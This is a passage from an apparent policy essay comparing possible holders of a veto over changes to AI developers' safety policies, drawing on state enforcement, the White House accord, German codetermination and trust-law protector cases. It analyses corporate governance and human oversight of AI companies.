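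Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so the attorney general would presumably ask the court to order compliance. Only he and OpenAI are parties, so an SSC member or a member of the public could not sue under it. But the agreement avoids the worst problem at Ben & Jerry's, because someone outside the company has a clear right to sue. Not For Private Gain noted after the deal that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

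The memorandum has no end date, but the Foundation's approval rights last only while it holds its special shares. Its own board decides whether to give up those shares. Most of that board's members also sit on the commercial board, so this may be the weakest point in the arrangement. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence.

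Attorneys general don't depend on a developer for money, and voters elect them in both states, but they have an interest in keeping large employers. The California memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact, and its first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters in the state. The attorneys general's power over OpenAI comes from charity law, which gives them no similar power over a developer without a controlling non-profit.

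Attorneys general might also be too slow. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would update its framework, and restarted its largest training run ten days later. A 21-day review that began with the announcement would not have finished before the restart. An attorney general seems better suited to checking that the SSC was asked for its approval than to judging a threshold for biological risk.

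### What the law requires when a policy changes

Some safety policies are now partly binding by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

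| Rule | What a developer must do after changing its policy | Type of duty | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a materially changed text, with a justification, within 30 days | Publication | Nobody's |
| RAISE Act | Publish a materially changed text | Publication | Nobody's |
| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why | Notification | Nobody's |

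Under SB 53, the public might not see a change until a month after the developer made it. The AI Office learns of a change sooner and in more detail, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its reply. The European Commission can later require a developer to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the EU market. Like the SSC's power to halt releases, this power limits what the developer does under a policy but doesn't give anyone a vote on the policy's text.

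California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the penalty.

The developer also decides which document the penalty applies to. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain describes as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical capability, and to work with third parties on evaluations. The Frontier Governance Framework omits the first commitment and replaces the second with only a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A consent rule should therefore name every document it covers and extend to any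 replacements.

### Government institutes

A government institute has access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that no private evaluator can match. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing advanced models, and they finished it by August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The reviews are voluntary. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had not published the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding the reviews are.

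A government may also want faster development than the developer does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the administration's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI has reportedly proposed that several AI companies give the government a 5% stake, so the government would profit from their growth. CAISSI might not be able to resist such interests. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

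A government veto would obstruct the wrong changes if the government wanted a looser safety policy than the current one. Suppose the policy has a strictness of 3, the board wants 4 and the government wants 2. The board could tighten the policy to 4 on its own, but a government with a veto would block any tightening. It would also let a later, more commercial board loosen the policy to 2.

A developer could reduce this danger by limiting the government's veto to changes that loosen the policy, and to subjects on which governments are usually cautious, such as protecting models from foreign spies. It could also give the veto to a foreign institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release and is less exposed to pressure from the White House. But an American developer might struggle to justify giving a foreign government that power.

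### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

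The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
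| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The commitment on board committees is also weaker than the others, since each company only "will aim" to hold the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

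Under the accord, auditors assess and report. They can't block a release or a policy change, and the board committee has to make sure problems are fixed. An auditor can resign or refuse to give a favourable opinion. In financial auditing this is a serious threat, because listed companies are legally required to file audited accounts. But an AI developer whose safety auditor resigned could hire another.

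Two people in the auditing business have complained about the lack of rules for choosing auditors. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from an accreditation requirement, but the complaint is reasonable because a developer that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

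An auditor could hold a useful veto over procedure. A consent rule could require an auditor to certify, before an amendment takes effect, that the change log is complete, that the trustees have received every relevant test result, and that the amendment permits nothing beyond what it states. Auditors are used to checking such things, but they have less experience deciding how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards.

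### Independent evaluators

Specialist evaluators are better qualified to judge the substance of a change. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence and disagreed with some of the company's reasoning. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for work could lose money by refusing a change. If a refusal cut its chance of renewing a $10 million contract from 90% to 50%, it would lose $4 million in expected revenue.

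The developer can pay for the work without creating this incentive if someone else decides whether to renew the contract. An independent trust could appoint the evaluator for a fixed term, with the whole fee committed in advance. Donors could pay instead, but the evaluator's ties to them might also be disputed. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk.

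Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits. If they could be sued for approving a harmful change but not for blocking a needed one, they would have a reason to refuse too often. A contract could bar the developer from suing them over good-faith decisions, but it could not stop injured outsiders from suing. The developer could promise to cover the cost of those suits, preferably through insurance bought in advance, since an evaluator that had to ask the company for money during a lawsuit would be less independent.

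A broader objection is that nobody elected an evaluator to decide how the world should manage dangerous technology. Nobody elected the developer's board either, and a veto would only let the evaluator keep in place a policy the board had already adopted, not write a new one. The objection is stronger if the existing policy has become dangerous and the evaluator won't let the board replace it. The developer could require the evaluator to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed, and let the board and the trust jointly dismiss the evaluator for neglect.

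### Insurers

An insurer has a financial reason to care about safety, and it already has a weak veto because it can refuse to renew a developer's coverage or charge more for it. It can also see the developer's confidential information before agreeing to insure it. But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay.

Suppose a change to a safety policy raises the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%, which increases expected harm by $100 million a year. If the developer's insurer has its liability capped at $1 billion, its expected payout rises by only $1 million a year, so it might accept the change for a slightly higher premium. Insurers could be quite good at discouraging frequent, moderate accidents, but for the catastrophes that safety policies mainly address, their interests are too far from the public's for them to hold a veto.

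### An industry body and rival developers

The signatories of the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These talks could lead to an industry body that approves changes to safety policies, but the accord does not give the signatories that power. American nuclear operators created a comparable body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects plants and pressures their managers, but a federal regulator holds the power to close a plant.

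Developers understand one another's technology better than almost anyone else, but they are also the least independent candidates. A rival might refuse a needed change in order to delay a competing product. Two developers might also agree to approve each other's looser policies, in which case neither veto would protect the public. Developers would also be reluctant to show competitors the secret evidence behind a change.

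US antitrust law makes the arrangement even riskier. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers would have to show that an agreement existed. A rule requiring Google to approve OpenAI's safety policy would be a written agreement, so a plaintiff would only have to show that it restrained competition unreasonably.

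A safety purpose would not automatically protect the companies. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on whether an electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel conduit makers recruited new members for the association that wrote the code, and these members helped defeat the proposal by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Allied Tube, a leading steel conduit maker. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but it objected to people with a financial interest controlling the vote.

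This suggests that an industry body should keep developers' employees out of its decisions on particular companies. Developers could fund the body and suggest general standards, while independent experts could vote on each change. The companies could also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a government case, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing.

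### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Independence and pressure | Technical competence | Speed | Access to secrets | Power to refuse today | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Fairly independent, but wants jobs in the state | Low without hired experts | Weeks | Can demand facts in some cases | Can go to court | Low |
| Government institute | Exposed to the administration | High on weapons and hacking | Uncertain | High, including classified material | None, as reviews are voluntary | Low |
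| Independent evaluator | Depends on who appoints and pays it | High | Days to months | High if the developer agrees | Only by contract | High without protection |
| Auditor | Usually chosen and paid by the developer | High on procedure | Weeks | High if the developer agrees | Can withhold a favourable opinion | Fairly high |
| Insurer | Cares about its own losses | Moderate | Weeks | Moderate | Can refuse cover | Limited by the policy |
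| Industry body | Exposed to its members | High | Slow if members must agree | Limited by rivalry | None yet | Antitrust risk |
| Rival developer | Very low | Very high | Could delay on purpose | Very low | Only by contract | Severe antitrust risk |

An independent evaluator appointed by a trust seems best placed to hold a veto over the substance of a change. It has no power of its own, so the developer would have to grant it the veto by contract. The most promising design may be for the developer to also make a promise to an attorney general, as OpenAI did for the SSC, so that the attorney general could sue if the developer ignored the evaluator. But an attorney general might not accept that role at a company with no charity to supervise.

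### A named evaluator or a panel

A consent rule could name one evaluator or create a panel from which any one member may be chosen for each change. Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently, and each approves 80% of needed changes and 40% of harmful ones.

| Rule | Needed changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One named evaluator | 80% | 40% |
| One member drawn by lot | 80% | 40% |
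| Drawn by lot, with up to two resubmissions to new members | 99% | 78% |
| Developer picks a member it knows will approve, if there is one | Over 99.9% | 92% |

A panel is therefore almost useless against harmful changes if the developer can choose which member reviews them. Letting the developer resubmit a refused proposal to a different member is nearly as damaging, so a revised proposal should go back to the member who refused the original.

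The main advantage of drawing by lot is that it makes the veto harder for an interested party to control. In the earlier example, such a party could win over an evaluator with 3 units of resources. If it has to act before the draw, 3 units give it only a one-in-five chance of influencing the member who is drawn, and it would need 15 to be certain. This protects against attempts to block a needed change as well as attempts to pass a harmful one. Once the party knows who has been drawn, it again needs only 3 units, so the draw should take place as late as possible.

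A panel can also keep working if one member closes or accepts work from the developer. But five organisations would need access to the developer's secrets, and each would have less experience of its systems. A member that expected to review only one change in five would also have less reason to build a good relationship with the board.

There may not be five good evaluators either. If only two of the five are as skilled as those above, and the others approve 70% of needed changes and 50% of harmful ones, a random draw passes 74% of needed changes and 46% of harmful ones. Naming one of the skilled evaluators would be better on both counts. Until the field grows, a developer should probably name one evaluator for a fixed term, and a substitute to take over if the first has a conflict of interest or can't act in time. The trust should choose both. Anthropic's trustees already have to approve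 the company's external reviewers, so this would extend their powers only modestly.

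## Employees as holders of a veto

A developer's employees build and test its models, while outside evaluators know only what the developer lets them see. But employees depend on the developer for their pay, and many own its stock. German law has long given employees a share in company decisions. This system, called codetermination, offers several templates for an employee veto and some evidence about its effects.

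### How codetermination works in Germany

A large German company has a management board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints, oversees and can dismiss the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board if the company has more than 500 employees, and half if it has more than 2,000. Even half the seats don't usually give employees a veto. If a vote is tied twice, the chair gets a second vote, and the shareholders' representatives can choose the chair if the board can't elect one by a two-thirds majority. So on a board of 20, the shareholders' ten representatives can win any dispute if they all vote together.

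Works councils are bodies that employees elect at their workplace. Management needs a works council's agreement on certain matters, such as daily working hours, overtime and software that can monitor employees' performance. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair who votes only if the others are tied. The board's ruling replaces the missing agreement, so the works council can stop management from acting alone but doesn't have the final say.

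Works councils have much less power over business decisions. Before closing a plant, management has to consult the council and negotiate over compensation for the workers, but it can then go ahead. A change to a safety policy is closer to this kind of decision than to a change in working hours, so a developer that copied German law would probably give its staff only a right to be consulted.

The main exception is at Volkswagen, where employees hold ten of the 20 seats on the supervisory board. Under the Volkswagen Act, the company needs the approval of two thirds of the board to build or relocate a plant. That takes 14 votes, so any seven members can block the decision, and the chair's second vote cannot override them.

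| German rule | How the decision is made | Can employees block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A third of supervisory board seats | Majority vote | No |
| Half of supervisory board seats | Majority vote, with a second vote for the chair | Only if a shareholder representative helps them |
| Volkswagen's plant locations | Two thirds of the supervisory board | Yes |
| Working hours and monitoring software | Agreement with the works council | Yes, unless the conciliation board overrules them |
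| Closing a plant | Management, after consultation | No |

The Volkswagen rule explicitly covers building and relocating plants, but not closing them. When management said in 2024 that it might close German plants for the first time, the dispute ended in a deal that avoided immediate closures but would cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030. It's hard to know how much the rule contributed, because the workers had gone on strike and the state of Lower Saxony, which has a fifth of the votes in the company, also opposed closures.

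### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on employee directors comes from a change in German law. Until August 1994, most German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, whatever their size. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep their employee directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

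The paper found that employee directors had no effect on wages, or on how far companies shared their profits with workers. Companies with employee directors seemed, if anything, to invest more, although economists had often predicted that owners would invest less if workers could demand a share of the returns. An earlier version of the paper also found less outsourcing and no clear effect on profitability.

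This is a good research design because companies on either side of the date were otherwise similar. But employees held only a third of the seats, so they had a say in decisions but could not block them. Veto-player theory would predict little change from adding people whom the majority can outvote.

Results for boards where employees hold half the seats are less reliable, because only large companies have them. *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that German companies with such boards traded at a 31% discount to those whose employees held a third of the seats, though size or industry could explain part of that gap. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) found that equal representation protected skilled workers, but not unskilled ones, from layoffs when their industry was in trouble, and that employees accepted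 wages about 3.3% lower in return.

In 1991, Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation. *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, found no effect on how many people quit and at most small improvements in job quality. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mainly helped information flow and gained little power. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider literature in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found zero or small positive effects on both workers and companies. One of their explanations is that most codetermination laws give workers little authority.

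These studies measured outcomes such as wages, investment, productivity and job security, but not safety policy or whether employees block decisions that endanger outsiders. Perhaps the closest is a 2019 study of German companies by Scholz and Vitols, which found that those with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt substantive social policies such as targets for cutting emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with stronger codetermination may also have faced more public pressure.

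Volkswagen is a counterexample. Employees held half the seats on its supervisory board while it fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The employee directors may not have known about it. Their seats gave them a strong veto over where the company built its cars, but apparently no early warning about the software.

### Anthropic's employee stock

Anthropic created a class of stock for its employees when it went public. According to its prospectus, this Class E stock goes to employees other than the co-founders and has no economic rights, and its holders can vote "only on certain limited matters". Employees still have no formal role in changing the company's safety policy.

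Press accounts of those matters differ. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would have "tie-breaker votes" on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) described votes on "specified protections", which sounds broader. The most specific account is 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story. In that account, one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

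This fits the final prospectus as summarised in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), where one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. It also fits the description of a tie-breaker, since the employees would settle a disagreement between the trust and the committee.

A single seat can decide a vote on a board of seven. Suppose the three shareholder-elected directors want to loosen the safety policy and the designated director agrees, giving them a majority of four. The trust tries to remove the designated director to appoint someone stricter, but the nominating committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei, refuses. If the employees then side with the committee, the director stays and the looser policy stands.

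This may be part of what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although changing the trust's terms would be another way to do it. The founders don't all have to agree either, because any four of the seven control the special share that elects the other three directors (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

The employee check was new to the charter. In October, loops found nothing in the version then in force that let other shareholders override the trust. Compared with an unrestricted right to choose all four directors, the new arrangement can only weaken the trust. Employees who back the trust can defeat the committee's objection, but the trust would need no vote if the committee could not object.

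The effect also depends on how the company counts the votes. One vote per person would give a new recruit as much say as a senior researcher, while votes that grew with seniority or stock grants would favour people who had worked with the founders longest. If approval needed a majority of all employees, low turnout would make approval less likely. The wording of the question would then be very important, because a no could defeat either the trust's decision or the committee's objection.

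Breaking ties gives employees more influence than another veto might. On the strictness scale used earlier, suppose the board wants 4, the employees 5 and the trust 6. If all three had to approve a looser policy, the trust's veto would make the employees' veto redundant. If the employees instead break ties between the trust and the founders, their view decides the outcome.

### Would employees protect a safety policy?

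Employees are often the first to notice a problem. For example, an employee told OpenAI's directors about the GPT-4 test in India. The people who run a model's safety tests also know which results were borderline and which written safeguards are mostly not followed in practice, which a trustee might need months of briefings to learn.

Many employees also want more caution than their companies practise. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing such a letter by name risks annoying an employer, so the signatures probably reflect real concern. But the signatories were a minority of the many thousands of people these companies employ, and they were not a random sample.

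The letter also asked for something that would bind every developer. Someone could sign it and still vote to loosen their own company's policy, believing that one company's restraint achieves little. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company holds much the same view, and that it is willing to host outside evaluators by itself but wants the rest of the effort to cover the whole industry. The limited effect of acting alone was also the main argument for ending Anthropic's pause commitment, and it's quite possible that most of its staff would have approved that change.

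Google staff changed a company policy without any vote in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Employees won that pledge when they were angry and well organised, but Google dropped it in February 2025 without needing their consent.

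The most important evidence against relying on employees comes from OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reversed course. Stokel-Walker also mentions heavy pressure from investors. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal days earlier, signed the employees' letter.

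Staff had several reasons to support Altman. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk. Others may have liked him or thought the board incompetent. Employees also had to judge the dismissal without the board's evidence. They were choosing a leader, not voting on a safeguard, so the episode is weaker evidence of how they would treat an amendment.

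Some people may have signed because their colleagues had. A secret ballot would have removed that pressure, but it might not have changed the result. About 700 of 770 employees signed, so roughly 45% of the signatories would have had to vote against Altman to deny him a majority.

Employees still depend on the company after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it and said it had never taken back anyone's vested stock, though the threat alone can keep people quiet.

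Employees seem considerably better at noticing a bad change than at opposing a popular chief executive over one. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's arrangement, because the Class E vote is used when the trust and a committee that includes a founder disagree. Employees chose to work for the founders, and probably know them much better than they know the trustees.

### Which employees should vote

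A developer that wanted its staff's consent to safety policy changes could ask all employees, ask only those who work on safety, or have the staff elect a small council.

| Voters | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Hard to pressure or pack | Most can't see the secret evidence |
| Safety staff | Understand the evidence | Management decides who is on the team |
| Elected council | Can see secrets and have job protection | Few people to win over |

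Equity gives an employee less financial reason to vote for a looser policy when there are many voters, because her vote is less likely to decide the result. Suppose she owns $2 million of stock and a looser policy would raise its price by 2%, a gain of $40,000. If she is one of 4,001 voters and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that her vote is decisive is about 1.3%, so it is worth about $500 to her on average. On a council of nine, the chance is about 27% and her vote is worth nearly $11,000.

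An employee who owns company stock has only a small chance of deciding a large ballot, so she could vote for what she thought was right with little risk to her own finances. But she would have little reason to spend a weekend reading the proposal. And if owning the stock has already led her to believe that looser safeguards are safe, the small chance of deciding the vote won't correct her judgement.

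Safety staff would need less persuading than other employees to read a proposed change, but management could change the outcome of their vote by hiring or reassigning people. If 60 people on a safety team of 100 oppose a change, management can get a majority by adding 21 supporters or moving 21 opponents to other work. With the same split among 4,000 employees, it would have to hire 801 supporters. A developer could make this harder by fixing the list of voters twelve months before a proposal. California's SB 53 may help in deciding who belongs on the list, since its whistleblower rules already apply specifically to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

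An elected council is probably the best of the three, mainly because a developer can't show thousands of people the details of how its model might help someone build a weapon. German law is a useful guide to protecting the council's members. Employees elect a works council by secret ballot for four years, and the employer pays its costs and can't normally dismiss members during their term or for a year afterwards. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council must assess the use of AI.

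These protections don't prevent bribery. Between the mid-1990s and 2005, Volkswagen's personnel chief, Peter Hartz, arranged about €2 million in secret bonuses for the head of its works council, Klaus Volkert, and courts later convicted both men. A briber might pay far more to influence a council with a veto over an AI developer's safety policy. Such a council should publish its members' pay. It should not also negotiate wages, because it could then legally trade a safeguard for a raise.

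Employees should elect the council by secret ballot, but the council's own votes should be published after a delay. A secret ballot makes it harder for managers to punish employees for their votes, and it discourages vote buying because a buyer can't check how anyone voted. Council members act on behalf of employees, who need to know how their representatives voted. Publication would let employees replace a member who approved every change, and the ban on dismissal would protect a member who rejected one.

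Even a well-designed employee council would be a poor substitute for a trust's veto, because its members would own stock and admire the founders just as their colleagues do. It would be more useful alongside that veto. A developer could let the council block any loosening of the safety policy until the trustees had heard its objections in private and seen the test results behind them. This would use what employees know without depending on them to defeat their own chief executive.

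## What trust law offers

A developer that gives someone a veto has to decide how that person should use it and who can sue if they misuse it. Lawyers have debated both questions for years, mostly in relation to families' offshore trusts.

In a trust, a settlor transfers property to trustees, who legally own it but must use it for other people, the beneficiaries. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one, and its purpose mirrors the company's mission. Some trusts also have a protector, who is not a trustee but holds powers such as consenting to amendments or removing trustees. Protectors became common offshore in the mid to late 1980s, because a trust company in Bermuda or Jersey usually knew little about the family whose money it looked after.

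For a safety policy, the developer's board would correspond to the trustees, since it makes the decisions, and the veto holder would correspond to the protector. If Anthropic's trustees could veto policy changes, they would be protectors in this sense, despite their title.

### How a consent clause works

The X Trusts, a group of family trusts worth billions of pounds, are a useful example. Briggs and Richards (2026) set out the trusts' terms in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, a judgment for the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal. The trustees propose a payment of capital or a dealing in certain shares, and can go ahead only with the protectors' prior written consent. A clause on amending a safety policy can use the same steps, but a developer should be careful about copying the trusts' rules for when something goes wrong.

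| Situation | Rule in the X Trusts | Danger for a safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| There is no protector | Trustees need no consent | The developer gains from leaving the office empty |
| Joint protectors disagree | Trustees consult them, then decide alone | One friendly protector cancels the veto |
| A protector needs a successor | Protectors appoint successors, and the trustees can do so by default | The developer may get to choose who checks it |
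| The protector wants to stand down from a decision | It can waive its consent, or give up the power for good | A captured protector can end the veto by itself |

In veto-player theory, adding a veto player never makes change easier. Under the rule on disagreement, however, adding a protector can make change easier, because all the protectors must agree to refuse it. If each protector would independently refuse 60% of harmful changes, two protectors would block 36% of them and three would block about 22%.

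A family might reasonably prefer these rules because they let the trustees keep running the trust. The following model clause for a safety policy mostly reverses these rules.

1. The company may not change this policy, or do anything its current text forbids, without the protector's prior written consent. Silence is not consent.
2. The board proposes a change by sending the protector the full text, its reasons and all relevant test results. Consent given without them has no effect.
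3. The protector uses its own judgement to decide whether the change serves this policy's purpose of preventing catastrophic harm. It may not use its power for any other end.
4. A protector with a personal or financial interest in a change must declare it and let the alternate decide.
5. If there is no protector, the alternate acts. If there is no alternate either, the company may only make this policy more demanding.
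6. The protector names a successor and an alternate in advance. If it has not, a named outside institution chooses them.
7. The protector may enforce this clause in court at the company's expense, and may not waive it.

The first part covers one-off exceptions as well as amendments, because owners have often got round a consent body by taking a step its rule did not name. The second part leaves the drafting to the board but makes it risky to hide a bad result. The third part settles what consent means, which was disputed in court for five years in the X Trusts case, and forbids withholding consent to extract concessions.

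The rules on conflicts and vacancies depend on having an alternate, who should get the same briefings as the protector. Without one, a protector with a conflict could only vote anyway or leave the office effectively empty. Courts can sometimes help, and Guernsey's Royal Court has removed and replaced protectors, according to Mondaq's *Removal of a protector*, but lawsuits are slow. The long-empty seat on Anthropic's board suggests that vacancies are a realistic worry.

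Letting protectors choose their successors keeps the company out of the choice, although a poor protector may well choose another poor one. The last part of the clause gives the protector the right to sue, which Ben & Jerry's independent directors mostly lacked. The clause would still need a safeguard to stop the board from deleting it.

### Whether a protector owes anyone a duty

A fiduciary is someone who has to act loyally for others. Briggs and Richards list the main constraints on a fiduciary protector: it may not profit from the role or have conflicting interests, and it must use its powers for their proper purpose. For example, it may not use its veto to push trustees into accepting its views on matters that don't need its consent. The model clause adopts roughly the same rule against hold-up.

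An ordinary consent requirement imposes much less on whoever holds the veto. Briggs and Richards compare it to a lease that requires the landlord's consent before a tenant can sublet or keep a pet. Unless the lease or a statute says otherwise, the landlord can refuse unreasonably, though they may have to act in good faith. If a developer's contract gave an evaluator a veto and said nothing more, the evaluator might be able to refuse for almost any honest reason.

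American law usually makes protectors fiduciaries. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law for states to adopt. *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018) explains that the Act gives a trustee's duties to anyone who holds a trustee's powers, whatever their title. A protector therefore has the same duties as a trustee "in a like position and under similar circumstances". A trustee who follows the protector's directions only has to avoid wilful misconduct.

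The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter; definitions* also treats anyone with authority to consent to a trustee's decisions as a fiduciary, but it lets the trust's terms remove that status. This can leave a gap in liability. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* asks whom a beneficiary can sue if the protector is not a fiduciary and the law excuses the trustee for following instructions.

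Under the same Delaware statute, a trustee who asks for consent and doesn't get it is usually not liable for losses that result from the refusal. The provision does not excuse a trustee for a harmful act that the protector approved. A safety policy could sensibly copy this. The board should not be liable for obeying a refusal, but it should remain responsible for a bad change the protector approved, so that it can't use the approval to avoid blame.

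### Two views of what consent means

The trustees of the X Trusts wanted to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. The protectors were inclined to refuse because they thought the division unfair and feared that the trusts' large shareholding in one company would lose value if the branches could not agree to vote their shares together. The trustees asked the Bermuda courts whether the protectors could refuse a proposal just because they disagreed with it.

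On the wide view, a protector exercises its own judgement and can refuse a decision that reasonable trustees could have made. On the narrow view, it checks only whether properly informed trustees could reasonably have made the decision, and has to consent if they could.

Bermuda's Supreme Court chose the narrow view in 2021, and its Court of Appeal agreed in 2023. The courts reasoned that the trustees were the main decision-makers and the protectors were only watchdogs. If protectors could judge the merits as well, they would duplicate the trustees' work and might cause deadlock. A dispute about whether a decision was lawful would be easier to settle, because a court could rule on it.

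A Jersey court took the wide view within weeks of the first Bermuda ruling. Birt (2021), in *In the matter of The Piedmont Trust and the Riviera Trust*, asked why a settlor would appoint a trusted friend to carry out a check that needs a lawyer and that a court could do anyway. Briggs and Richards quote his example of trustees who give a large sum to a young grandchild. Such a gift would rarely be irrational, but a settlor might want a protector to stop it.

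Birt also said that a protector can explain its concerns and make suggestions, but can't say that it will accept only one particular outcome, because the decision belongs to the trustees. The protector in the Piedmont case would not accept a plan that gave each of three siblings 4.8% of the larger trust. It suggested an alternative, then consented to a plan that gave each of them 11%, which was very different from its suggestion.

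The Privy Council decided in favour of the wide view for the X Trusts on 19 March 2026. Its main reason was that the trust deeds required consent and put no limit on the grounds for refusing it. Other terms supported this reading. The protectors could give up their powers permanently, which would be odd if their job was to catch unlawful acts. If the protectors disagreed with each other, the trustees could proceed, even if one protector thought the proposal illegal. And the deeds required consent only for a few important decisions, whereas a settlor worried about legality would probably want every decision checked.

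Briggs and Richards accepted that deadlock was possible, but said that the settlor had deliberately built that possibility into the trusts and that trustees and protectors have a duty to look for common ground. The wide view is only a default, so a settlor can still choose the narrow one. The ruling will probably matter well beyond Bermuda, since the Privy Council is also the final court of appeal for the Cayman Islands (Cayman Compass, *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman’s trusts*, 2026). It does not bind the courts of Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic's trust.

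### What each view would mean for a looser policy

Suppose a board wants to drop a safeguard against biological misuse because its latest tests suggest a low risk, but experts disagree about how to read the results. A protector with the narrow role would check whether the board had seen the tests, weighed the relevant considerations and reached a conclusion a reasonable board could reach. If so, it would have to consent, even if it thought the board was wrong. A protector with the wide role could refuse if it thought the remaining risk was too high.

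For most disputed changes to safety policies, whether a protector could refuse consent would probably depend on whether its role was narrow or wide. Anthropic's reasons for ending its pause commitment, for example, were detailed enough that a protector with the narrow role would almost certainly have had to approve. A protector with the wide role could have refused because it found the new policy too risky.

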